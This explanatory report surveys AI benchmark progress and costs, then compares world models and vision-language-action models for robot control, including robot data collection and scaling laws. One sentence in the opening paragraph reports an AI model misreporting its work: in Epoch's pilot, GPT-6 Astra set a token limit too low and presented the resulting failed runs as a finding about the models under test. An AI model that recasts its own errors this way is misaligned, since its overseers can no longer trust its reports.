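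Epoch found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. They scored the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that a person could hand the task over. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models being tested.

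The paper suggests this is why the economic effects of AI lag behind its scores. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that is two-thirds acceptable, so a model can improve a great deal before it saves much time. The paper did drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the employee standard.

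### What the gains cost

The cost of reaching a given level of performance has kept falling since Epoch AI made that point against Ord. This helps answer another objection sceptics can raise, that developers are getting higher scores by using ever more computing power per question. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, matched GPT-6 Astra in November, about ten weeks after Astra came out, at about 15% of the cost per task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found the price of a given level of AI performance falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology.

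Record performance has also become cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results from fewer output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announces a lower price than the previous versions had. Prices are only a proxy for computing power, since a company can cut its margins to win customers, but the lower prices and token counts count against Ord's expectation that new records would need steeply more compute per task.

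Total spending, however, is rising. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of the models would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. Developers are getting a steady 14 points a year from resources that multiply every year, roughly as a law of diminishing returns would predict. Progress could slow if spending or the supply of chips stopped growing, even if the methods kept working.

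### Judging the plateau, and what would count as a slowdown

If a plateau means that scores have stopped rising, language models have not reached one. Several organisations that don't build the models measured gains in the autumn of 2026, and scores levelled off only on tests where they were already near the maximum.

If a plateau means that each gain costs more, the evidence is mixed. The price of using a model of a given ability is falling quickly, while the industry's total spending on computing is rising steeply. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that spending each new record required.

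The evidence best fits the idea that progress from pretraining has slowed while training models to reason has become the main source of gains. Models that answer without long reasoning improved at less than half the rate of those that reason, and GPT-4.5 gained little from a large increase in pretraining alone. "Plateau" is too strong even for pretraining, since models without long reasoning still improved by 6 points a year and developers still use pretraining as the base for all other training.

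If Epoch's trend line continues, the best score will be about 182 in November 2027. Because Fable 5.2 is above the line, the index could gain only eight points in a year and still be on trend. A best score below 178 would be a real slowdown, since it would be below the line by more than the usual margin of error and would mean slower progress than before reasoning models. The evidence would be more convincing if scores also stalled on tests with room for improvement, such as FrontierSWE v2, and if OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2027.

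If companies hold back their strongest models, public scores could level off while the technology keeps improving, so a plateau in those scores would not by itself show that the method had reached its limit. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science, and AI executives have jointly called for slower research.

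## The view that a robot needs a world model instead of a language model

LeCun objects that LLMs learn to predict the next word, not what happens next in the physical world. This matters most for robots, because a robot that misjudges how a cup slides can knock it to the floor, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake only produces a wrong sentence.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded the startup World Labs, makes a similar case in an essay quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). She writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while "world models learn the statistical structure of space and time", including how objects respond to force. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same article that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, because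 the geometry, the hand's motion and the contact with the cup are much more complex than the next word in a sentence.

LLMs do have the general knowledge. Suppose a robot has to push a cup slowly across a table. If it pushes too high up, the cup tips over instead of sliding, and elementary mechanics puts the limit at a height of

h = w / 2μ

where w is the width of the cup's base and μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and table. For a base 6 cm wide and a friction of 0.4, the limit is 7.5 cm. On a rubber mat with a friction of 0.8 it is 3.75 cm, so a push at 5 cm that works on the table would tip the cup on the mat. Current LLMs can state this rule and do the sum. Text doesn't give them the friction of the table in front of the robot, or the many similar quantities for which nobody has written down a rule, such as how far a half-full bag sags when a gripper lifts it by one corner.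 Supporters of world models think that a network has to learn these by watching things move.

Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. LeCun uses it to mean a network that predicts the results of an action. This sense is the more useful one for robots, because such a network can predict the result of each possible movement, and a program can then pick the movement with the best result. A world model could also reduce the number of real trials a robot needs to learn by trial and error, though Transformer notes that so far this works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

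### How a world model chooses a movement

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, presents a world model built to his design at Meta. In the first of two training stages, an encoder network turned more than a million hours of internet video into lists of numbers, called representations. The researchers hid patches of each video, and a second network learned to predict the representations of the hidden patches rather than their pixels. A network that must reproduce every pixel has to account for details it can't predict, such as the exact position of every blade of grass, as well as things it can, such as the path of a moving object. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

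Video alone doesn't show what a robot's own movements do. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a Franka arm and the recorded positions of its gripper. The predictor learned to use a scene and a movement to predict the representation of the scene a quarter of a second later. The recordings included failed attempts, which also show what a movement does.

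To control an arm, the system runs this loop:

1. Encode the current camera image x and a picture of the goal, giving z = E(x) and z_goal = E(x_goal).
2. Propose several hundred candidate movements of the gripper.
3. For each candidate a, predict the resulting scene P(z, s, a), where s is the gripper's present position.
4. Compare each prediction with the goal by adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers: cost(a) = ‖P(z, s, a) − z_goal‖₁.
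5. Keep the cheapest candidates, draw new ones close to them, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. Carry out the best movement, take a new picture and start again.

For a plan several movements long, a is a whole sequence, and the predictor runs repeatedly on its own output.

A representation in V-JEPA 2 has 360,448 numbers, but suppose it had only two, one for the cup's position along the table in centimetres and one for its tilt in degrees. The cup stands upright at 10 cm, the goal is an upright cup at 20 cm, and the gripper starts 1 cm behind the cup.

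| Candidate push | Predicted position | Predicted tilt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm, low on the cup | 14 cm | 0° | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 10 cm, low on the cup | 19 cm | 0° | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 13 cm, low on the cup | 22 cm | 0° | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 10 cm, near the rim | 13 cm | 90° | 7 + 90 = 97 |

The two best-scoring candidates are the low pushes of 10 and 13 cm, so the program draws new candidates around their average, 11.5 cm. One of these is an 11 cm push, which, by the predictor's estimate, would leave the cup upright at exactly 20 cm. The arm makes this push, but the cup catches on a sticky patch and stops at 17 cm. The next picture shows the cup there, so the program plans a push to move it the remaining 3 cm.

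Replanning matters because the model's predictions are rough. In one of Assran and colleagues' tests, the gripper was 10 cm from its goal, but a movement of about 5 cm scored best. An arm that planned once and stopped would have covered about half the distance.

### Results on real arms

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, took a different route at NVIDIA with a system named DreamZero. As *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) explains, a world-action model such as DreamZero differs from a VLA in predicting future camera images as well as the robot's actions. DreamZero began as a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Given an instruction, it generates a short video of the robot doing the task, along with the movements that match the video:

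p(video, movements | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(movements | video, past)

The second factor, inverse dynamics, gives the movement that leads from one picture to the next. DreamZero doesn't search through candidate movements, so it can work out the next 1.6 seconds of movement in about 0.15 seconds on powerful hardware. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement on a single consumer graphics card.

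The table gives the success rates of both systems on real Franka arms, next to those of VLAs that the same researchers tested.

| System | Task | Trials | Success | VLAs in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, June 2025 | Grasp a cup | 20 | 65% | Octo 15% |
| | Grasp a box | 20 | 25% | Octo 0% |
| | Pick up a cup and place it | 20 | 80% | Octo 15% |
| | Pick up a box and place it | 20 | 65% | Octo 10% |
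| DreamZero, February 2026 | 20 tasks with verbs absent from its robot data | 40 | 22.5% | GR00T N1.6 12.5%, π0.5 7.5% |

V-JEPA 2 worked in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to its training data, but the researchers gave it a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks they supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. V-JEPA 2 needed them because it planned only one movement ahead. Moving an empty gripper towards a cup doesn't make the scene look more like one in which the cup has already moved, so planning one step ahead doesn't favour that movement. Planning further ahead takes much more computation, since ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 sequences, and prediction errors accumulate. In effect, a person had worked out the order of the steps, a job SayCan gave to an LLM.

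DreamZero's lead in the table is small, with nine successes out of 40 against five and three. Ye and colleagues found a clearer difference on a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, where they gave partial credit for progress through each task. On ten tasks missing from the training data, such as untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% over 80 trials and the best VLA 16.3%. Partial credit gives higher scores than counting only completed tasks, however. On the Franka arm, DreamZero scored 49% for progress but completed the task in only 22.5% of trials.

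The same experiments come close to directly testing whether a robot learns more from a background in language or in video. When Ye and colleagues trained VLAs on the same 500 hours of robot data, starting from vision-language models that had never controlled a robot, the VLAs made less than 1% progress on the unfamiliar tasks. Making them larger didn't help even with simple pick-and-place tasks, although the researchers built the larger versions from only the first half of each language model's layers, which may have weakened them. After further training on each task, however, DreamZero was only about level with the best VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, for which the researchers had collected 33 and 40 hours of data, but well ahead at packing fruit, for which they had 12. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that video prediction helps most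 when robot data is scarce.

### Brooks's argument about touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that video is not enough either. Brooks ran a robotics group at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, even though she could see the match and still had feeling in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

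Brooks's main argument is that companies training robots on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, partly because people had already worked out how to record them in a form that preserves what a person needs. Speech recognition, for example, built on the work of telephone engineers who had found out which parts of the sound a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to store touch and replay it. Brooks also thinks these companies are wrong to teach robots a policy, which reacts only to the present sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

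He is also unimpressed by most talk of world models. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he accepts that the goal is reasonable but complains that everyone defines the term to suit themselves. He mocks projects that learn a world model from agents playing video games, since a game's source code already contains one. He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to stay "pathetic" beyond 2036.

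The objection applies to both V-JEPA 2 and DreamZero because they take in camera images and the positions of the robot's own parts. A light grip and a firm grip on a cup can look identical until the cup slips, and a camera can't show friction directly. Ye and colleagues accept that DreamZero struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

But the woman in the experiment still lit the match, slowly and clumsily, after losing touch at her fingertips. She had, however, learned the task with full sensation, which a robot would not have done. A world model also need not be limited to pictures. Ye and colleagues suggest that later versions could predict touch and force as well. Brooks himself praises an MIT device that records touch data while a person steers a robot hand fitted with sensors. His objection is therefore stronger against today's training data than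 against planning by prediction.

### Replies from the other side

General-purpose models have controlled robots better than LeCun's or Li's argument would suggest. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, October 2026) reports a test for the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot directly. Astra picked the named object out of three and put it in the correct container in 18 of 20 scenes. This result counts against the claim that simple pick-and-place needs a purpose-built world model, but it doesn't prove that text alone teaches spatial skill, because Astra takes in images as well as text. The test gives less evidence about whether Astra can predict how things slide, bend or tip, because the objects lay still until the gripper reached them.

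LLMs may already have learned something like a world model, because a network can predict the next sentence of a story about a dropped glass more easily if it somehow represents what happens to dropped glasses. If so, the dispute is about how detailed that representation is, and whether it is accurate enough to distinguish a 5 cm push from a 10 cm one.

Another reply is that world models need large amounts of physical data too. V-JEPA 2 needed more than a million hours of video, and DreamZero needed 500 hours of robot data on top of its video training. V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours of robot data, but all of it came from one type of arm at a table, and the system was so sensitive to camera position that the researchers tried several positions by hand before choosing one. Ye and colleagues tried to reduce the need for robot data by using 12 minutes of video of people doing nine unfamiliar tasks.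 DreamZero's average progress on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%, but the standard errors were about 8 and 10 points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

The two kinds of model could also work together. DreamZero's visual memory covers about six seconds, and Ye and colleagues say that long tasks will need either a much longer memory or a separate planner. An LLM could be that planner.

### Results that would favour each side

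The most useful comparison would test a general-purpose LLM and a world model on the same robot arm, with the same tasks and a few hundred trials each, but no one has run it yet. The tasks should depend on properties that a single picture doesn't show, such as pushing a cup that may be full or empty, or lifting a plate that may be wet. The results would support LeCun's view if the world model adjusted after the first slip while the LLM kept repeating the same push, and if newer LLMs did no better. They would weaken it if successive LLMs improved at these tasks, as they have at mathematics, without any training on robots.

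The 5-billion-parameter version of the video model DreamZero made 21% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, while the 14-billion-parameter version made 50%. If this trend continued at larger sizes, robots would improve as video generators do, even if language models plateaued.

Testing Brooks's claim would require a different experiment. Researchers would train the same robot hand with and without touch sensors, then have it strike matches or insert keys. If the camera-only hand did as well, Brooks would be wrong.

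## The view that a robot needs a model trained on physical data

Most robotics companies want to combine a language model's knowledge with physical experience, so they build vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are language models trained further on recordings of robot movements. In July 2026, the VLA MolmoAct still far outperformed, on the simulated LIBERO kitchen tasks, the general-purpose models that Anthropic had tried as direct controllers. Researchers still dispute whether a VLA's ability to cope with new situations comes from the language model or from the recordings. A plateau in language models would carry over to robots only to the extent that the language model supplies that ability.

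### How RT-2 turned an image into a movement

In March 2023, Google announced PaLM-E, a vision-capable language model with 12 billion parameters. It produced commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot translated each command into motion. According to Understanding AI, the team behind RT-2, which followed in July 2023, dropped the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the motion directly.

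This works because a token can be a number. Google gave RT-2 a camera image and asked what the robot should do to move a can of Coke, for example. RT-2 output a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number indicates whether to continue, the next three give the gripper's movement, the three after that give its rotation, and the last sets how far to open the fingers. Each number is one of 256 levels, so if the levels spanned 20 cm of travel, neighbouring levels would be 0.8 mm apart. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture and RT-2 output another string. This cycle repeated dozens of times for one task.

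Google could therefore train RT-2 much as developers pretrain any LLM, by teaching it to predict the next token in a recording. The recordings came from workers in three test kitchens, who over 17 months steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as opening drawers.

Researchers showed the benefit of starting from a language model when they put a can of Coke near framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot moved the can to the right photograph, although the robot recordings contained nothing about Swift. Karol Hausman, who was on the team, remembers huge excitement but also called the demonstration "totally unimpressive" because the movements were so clumsy. In another trial, the gripper lurched back and forth for several seconds before it got a strawberry into a bowl.

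The clumsiness came partly from slowness. The smallest version of RT-2, with 5 billion parameters, produced about five movements a second. Understanding Robots reports that the largest, which had 55 billion parameters and ran on four AI chips outside the robot, produced one to three.

### Why a VLA outputs a whole second of movement

RT-2's format uses eight tokens and a new image for each movement, so 50 movements a second would take 400 tokens and 50 images a second. Physical Intelligence, a startup that Hausman co-founded with four other members of the RT-2 team, avoids this by generating a chunk of up to 50 movements at once. The arm carries out one chunk while the network generates the next. The company's first VLA, π0, takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement.

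*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's April 2026 model, which has two main parts. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters, which started as Google's Gemma 3, reads up to four camera views, the joint positions and the instruction. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", reads the larger network's internal activations and produces the 50 movements. The researchers stop the action expert's training signal from altering the larger network, which trains on the steadier task of predicting tokens.

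The action expert uses flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a movement. In its basic form, the researchers mix a recorded chunk a with random noise ε during training:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. Given x, τ and the camera images, the network learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording. To produce a movement, π0.7 starts from pure noise and takes five steps, each of which adds a fifth of the network's output to x.

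The noise matters because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrations pass 5 cm to the left of a cup and half pass 5 cm to the right. A network trained to predict the movement directly by minimising squared error would output the average and drive the arm into the cup. In flow matching, the side depends on the starting noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, an ideal network moves a start 0.6 cm right of centre through 0.5, 1.2, 2.4 and 3.7 cm to 5.0 cm, and a start 0.6 cm left of centre ends 5 cm to the left. The same scene can therefore produce either movement, and both would be correct.

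Chunks make a robot slower to react. π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 movements in a chunk before it switches to a newer one. Those movements take 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on a robot that accepts 50 movements a second. If the cup slips just after the camera takes its picture, the arm follows the old chunk for at least that long. Ai and colleagues also train the network with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so that each new chunk continues smoothly from the movement already under way.

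### A slower model that gives the instructions

A network that produces movements this fast must be small. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters in all, and Understanding Robots notes that VLAs of this size are less robust than the largest LLMs and can't necessarily plan far ahead. Most companies therefore use a slower reasoning model to choose the steps of a task.

When π0.7 receives a request such as "clean the kitchen", a high-level policy writes the next step based on the scene, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator then draws what the cameras should show once the robot has made progress. The fast policy uses both the written step and the picture to produce its chunks. The generator draws a new picture whenever the step changes, or after four seconds. The two levels run in parallel, so the arm keeps moving while it waits for a new instruction.

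The picture supplies details that the sentence leaves out, such as how to grip the handle of the fridge. It helped most when an instruction went against the training recordings. For example, the recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never back, and the pictures were critical to success when the researchers asked for the reverse.

A person can also take the place of the high-level policy. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task missing from its robot recordings, by giving it instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato". After they trained the high-level policy on these instructions, π0.7 did about as well without the coach, and nobody had to steer the arm to teach it the task.

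Google DeepMind (2025) also released its VLA Gemini Robotics 1.5 alongside a second model. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that works as a "higher-level control system", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. ER 2 plans a task, looks things up on the web and passes each movement to the VLA. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that ER 2 can work out the next step while the robot is still on the present one. It was 91.3% accurate at locating the moment when an action should end, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, but only 57.4% accurate at judging which fifth of a task a robot had reached. A model that often misjudges how far a task has progressed may also be slow to detect that a grasp has stalled.

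In Google's newest system, a general-purpose LLM, Gemini 4 Argon, supervises the robot's decisions, so a better LLM improves the robot's planning even if nobody retrains the policy that moves it.

Tesla rejects the two-level design. Response.jp's *テスラ・Agility・PIなど、ヒューマノイド開発企業が AI 設計思想を議論* (2026) covers a panel in March at which Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described one network that takes in camera video and outputs actions, for both cars and humanoid robots. Deepak Pathak of the startup Skild AI preferred a single model with levels inside it. A single network doesn't have to compress its plan into a sentence, so it avoids losing information that way. However, the whole network has to run fast enough to control the hand, unless its designers let some parts run more slowly, in which case it starts to resemble the two-level design.

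### What the recent models achieved

The developers themselves measured all the results below.

| Model | Task and robot | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, April 2026 | Folding a T-shirt with two large UR5e arms | No laundry recordings from these arms | 80% |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Folding boxes | About one hour of robot data for the task | 99% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Precise insertion with two Franka arms | Two-fingered grippers | 89.6% |
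| | Unscrewing a light bulb, Apollo humanoid | Five-fingered hands | 92% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb, Apollo humanoid | Five-fingered hands | 36% |
| | Closing a ziplock bag, Apollo humanoid | Five-fingered hands | 40% |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten short tasks, such as opening a jar | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| | | Brief training on five minutes of demonstrations | 83% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Sorting metal brackets, Apollo 2 humanoid | Pilot on working production lines | 96% |

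The T-shirt result is impressive because the UR5e arms are heavier and longer than the arms used to record the laundry data, and need a different grasp. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with ten people who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The people succeeded 80.6% of the time. More generally, π0.7 often succeeds in over 90% of attempts on tasks from its training data, and in 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The researchers caution that their data is so varied that they can't be sure which tasks are really new.

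The startup Generalist focuses on how little data a new task needs. The company's *GEN-1* reports 99% success on three tasks after about one hour of robot data for each. On the same tasks, Generalist's earlier model GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a network with no pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 also folded 200 boxes in a row. At about 12 seconds a box, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would still fail on about three boxes an hour.

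Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* goes further by removing the training step. A person does the task once, holding a pair of grippers fitted with sensors, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The model then attempts the task without any change to its parameters, much as a chatbot can follow an example in its prompt. When the researchers gave the model one recording of opening a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and worked out the movements in between. They had never trained the model to learn from a demonstration this way.

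At 59%, the method is far from dependable, and all ten tasks were short. But further training raised the average to 83% with ten adjustments to the network, whereas earlier robot models typically took tens of thousands. These adjustments changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, so Generalist infers that the model already had most of the skill.

The results for Gemini Robotics 2 depend heavily on the robot's hand and on the direction of the task. When a robot unscrews a bulb, the thread already guides the motion. To screw one in, the robot first has to line up two threads that its own fingers may hide from the camera. Google also offers a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that this smaller model adapts to a new robot body within hours, from fewer than 200 examples.

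*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the November version Google's most capable VLA. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Google tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. These are presumably relative increases. If so, they can't apply to everything Google tested in July, because a 30% increase on 89.6% would exceed 100%. Doubling the 36% success rate on the light bulb task would bring it to 72%.

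The factory result is the strongest evidence that such models can work outside a laboratory. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the robot picked loose brackets out of bins, laid them in trays in the order each car needed, and corrected gaps on its own. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of further training. If the 96% refers to single brackets, about two in three trays of ten would be right without correction. Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, said the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays Ars Technica. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on specific jobs and the ability to do many.

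### Where the data comes from

Robots have no equivalent of the web, which already held billions of pages when people began training language models on it. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao Maoqing, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot, estimated that robot data is more than 10,000 times smaller than the data behind leading language models, whether one counts tokens or hours. He thought a robot might need 100 million hours of data to understand open-ended requests and succeed at 70–80% of common tasks from the start, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. Yao also runs Maniformer, a company that sells robot data, so he benefits if others believe these estimates.

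The gap also looks very large by other measures. GEN-1 trained on about half a million hours of recordings. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take about 25 million hours to read aloud at an ordinary speed, or 50 times as long, and later models have trained on far more text. The comparison is loose, because an hour of video and hand movements contains much that speech doesn't.

Companies have several ways to get more:

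- Steering a robot remotely gives recordings of exactly the camera images and joint movements that the policy will later have to match. It is also slow. The operator can't feel what the gripper touches, sees the scene poorly and works with a delay, so the recorded movements are hesitant, and each operator needs a robot.
- Wearable devices and handheld grippers record people doing ordinary work, without a robot. Generalist trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 entirely on such data, so the hour of robot data for each new task was GEN-1's first experience of a robot's body.
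- First-person video, from a camera on someone's head, is cheaper still and shows far more kinds of task, but it doesn't record the forces or the exact position of each finger.

At the panel in March, Agility Robotics described these sources as a pyramid, with a small amount of valuable data at the top and a large amount of less useful data at the bottom. Pathak also said there that his company uses as little data from the top as possible and relies on pretrained models for the rest, as Expansión's *Ya hay 177 robots por cada 10,000 empleados* (2026) reports.

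Wearable devices have made data much easier to buy. ChinaTalk, whose writers attended the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026, reports that Maniformer has collected over a million hours since February. It pays people 80 yuan (about $12) for each usable hour of housework they record with its grippers, and rejects much of what they submit, for example when they work too fast. At that rate, Yao's 100 million hours would cost about $1.2 billion in wages, which the largest companies could afford. Finding enough variety may be harder, since another recording of someone folding a towel adds little when there are already thousands.

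Low-quality recordings can be useful. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording in π0.7's training data with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When π0.7 runs, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, the researchers trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. Adding worse recordings kept improving performance when the models were trained with the labels, but could reduce it when they were trained without them.

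Simulation would avoid most of the cost, because a computer can run thousands of robots at once without breaking any real objects. For its newest VLA, Google used Gemini 4 Argon to create thousands of simulations from camera recordings of real scenes. But a simulator has to get the physics right, which is difficult for soft objects. Twelve numbers describe a plate's position, its orientation and how fast each is changing. A shirt has no fixed shape, so a simulator might track the position and velocity of 5,000 points on the cloth, which takes 30,000 numbers. It also has to work out which parts of the cloth touch each other and how much the particular fabric grips and stretches. If it gets these wrong, a policy may learn a fold that works only in the simulator.

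Pathak said that Skild therefore uses simulation mainly for walking, where the robot mostly touches firm ground, and real data mainly for handling objects. Elluswamy warned of another problem, that neural-network simulators can learn to show only futures in which the action succeeds, so developers have to keep correcting them with real data.

The two approaches compete for investment. ChinaTalk found that the data companies in Austin were betting on scale, while several startups were betting that simulation would soon be good and cheap enough to replace them. One entrepreneur predicted that none of the data companies would exist the following year.

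### Generalist's scaling law

Companies would have a strong reason to pay for more recordings if they knew how much each additional hour helped. Generalist published an estimate in November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes how the company pretrained models on subsets of its 270,000 hours of recordings and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. It measured the error when the models predicted the next movement in recordings that they hadn't seen. The error followed

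L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. The form matches the law that Kaplan and colleagues found for text, and so does the drawback. If α were 0.1, close to their value for text, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a more successful robot. In a recording, a person has already kept the hand on course, so the model never has to deal with its own mistakes. On a real arm, an error of a few millimetres changes the next camera image, and later errors can build on it. Generalist therefore also ran trials on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often, but the highest success rates, up to 99%, also needed more than 550 hours of data for the tasks themselves.

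Generalist measured the law on its own models and recordings, so the law deserves less confidence than the laws for text, which several groups have reproduced. The jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1 doesn't confirm it either, because the company changed the training methods as well as the amount of data.

Generalist also found that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early on, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. This may explain why Ye and colleagues gained nothing by enlarging their VLAs, since their 500 hours of robot data may have been too little for size to matter.

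Variety seems to matter at least as much as volume. Generalist concluded this from comparing models trained on different collections of data, and Physical Intelligence tested it in a controlled experiment. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short new tasks, though both had the same amount of data. A law based only on hours or movements would have predicted the same result for both.

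### Language or physical experience

Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that roboticists had worried for years that all of the generalisation might be "just coming from the language model-y stuff", which would make robot data a thin layer on top. He said GEN-1.5 was "washing away" the concern, because the physical data was now producing generalisation that was hard to ignore. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* says the company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, and calls training on images and language a "crutch" for a field that still lacks data.

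His best evidence is that GEN-1.5 can learn a task from a demonstration without any words. The model also improvised after Generalist trained it for a few steps on recordings of someone sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot used a banana as a brush, and when given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched 1.9 million pretraining scenes for anything similar and found no close match, but the search relied on text descriptions, so it could have missed a similar movement with a different label.

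The evidence for language is that knowledge from outside the robot data helped robots identify the right object or goal. RT-2 could find Taylor Swift only because its language model had trained on her name and face. π0.7 beat earlier models at requests such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup, and did better still with pictures from an image generator trained on the web. Such knowledge helped much less with the unfamiliar movements in Ye and colleagues' experiment, on which VLAs made almost no progress.

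On this evidence, language models mostly help a robot work out what someone wants, and physical data mostly teaches it how to move. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects. Generalist's baseline had neither language nor physical pretraining and averaged 19%, which shows that pretraining helps but not which kind. A fair test would train two identical networks on the same 270,000 hours of recordings, start only one of them from a language model, and try both on new requests and new movements. If Florence is right, starting from a language model should make little difference to the movements.

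Some people who build these systems doubt that more recordings will be enough. Kyle Vedder, who co-wrote the π0.7 paper, calls robot learning "science rich and data poor" in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He thinks that a robot trained only to imitate people will stay unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting it by hand for every new task. He proposes copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, letting the robot practise there by reinforcement learning, and then returning it to the real world. At a robotics conference in July, a researcher from the group of Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told 量子位 that no leading American company in the field, including his own group's, was close to maturity (*美国具身也没成熟*, 2026).

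On the first day of the November conference in Austin, Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a test of controlling two robot arms. Many specialised models had scored far lower. ChinaTalk's writers heard speakers and students joke about losing their jobs, and thought the announcement could be taken to mean that training specialised models had been a mistake.

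That conclusion depends on what the general-purpose models were trained on. Vedder claims that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on first-person video of people and on recordings of remotely steered robots, and that this explains its sudden skill with robots. He is describing another company's training data, so he may be mistaken. If he is right, Astra is itself a model trained on physical data, and its success supports Florence's side as much as the other.

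## The view that a general-purpose model can run the robot itself

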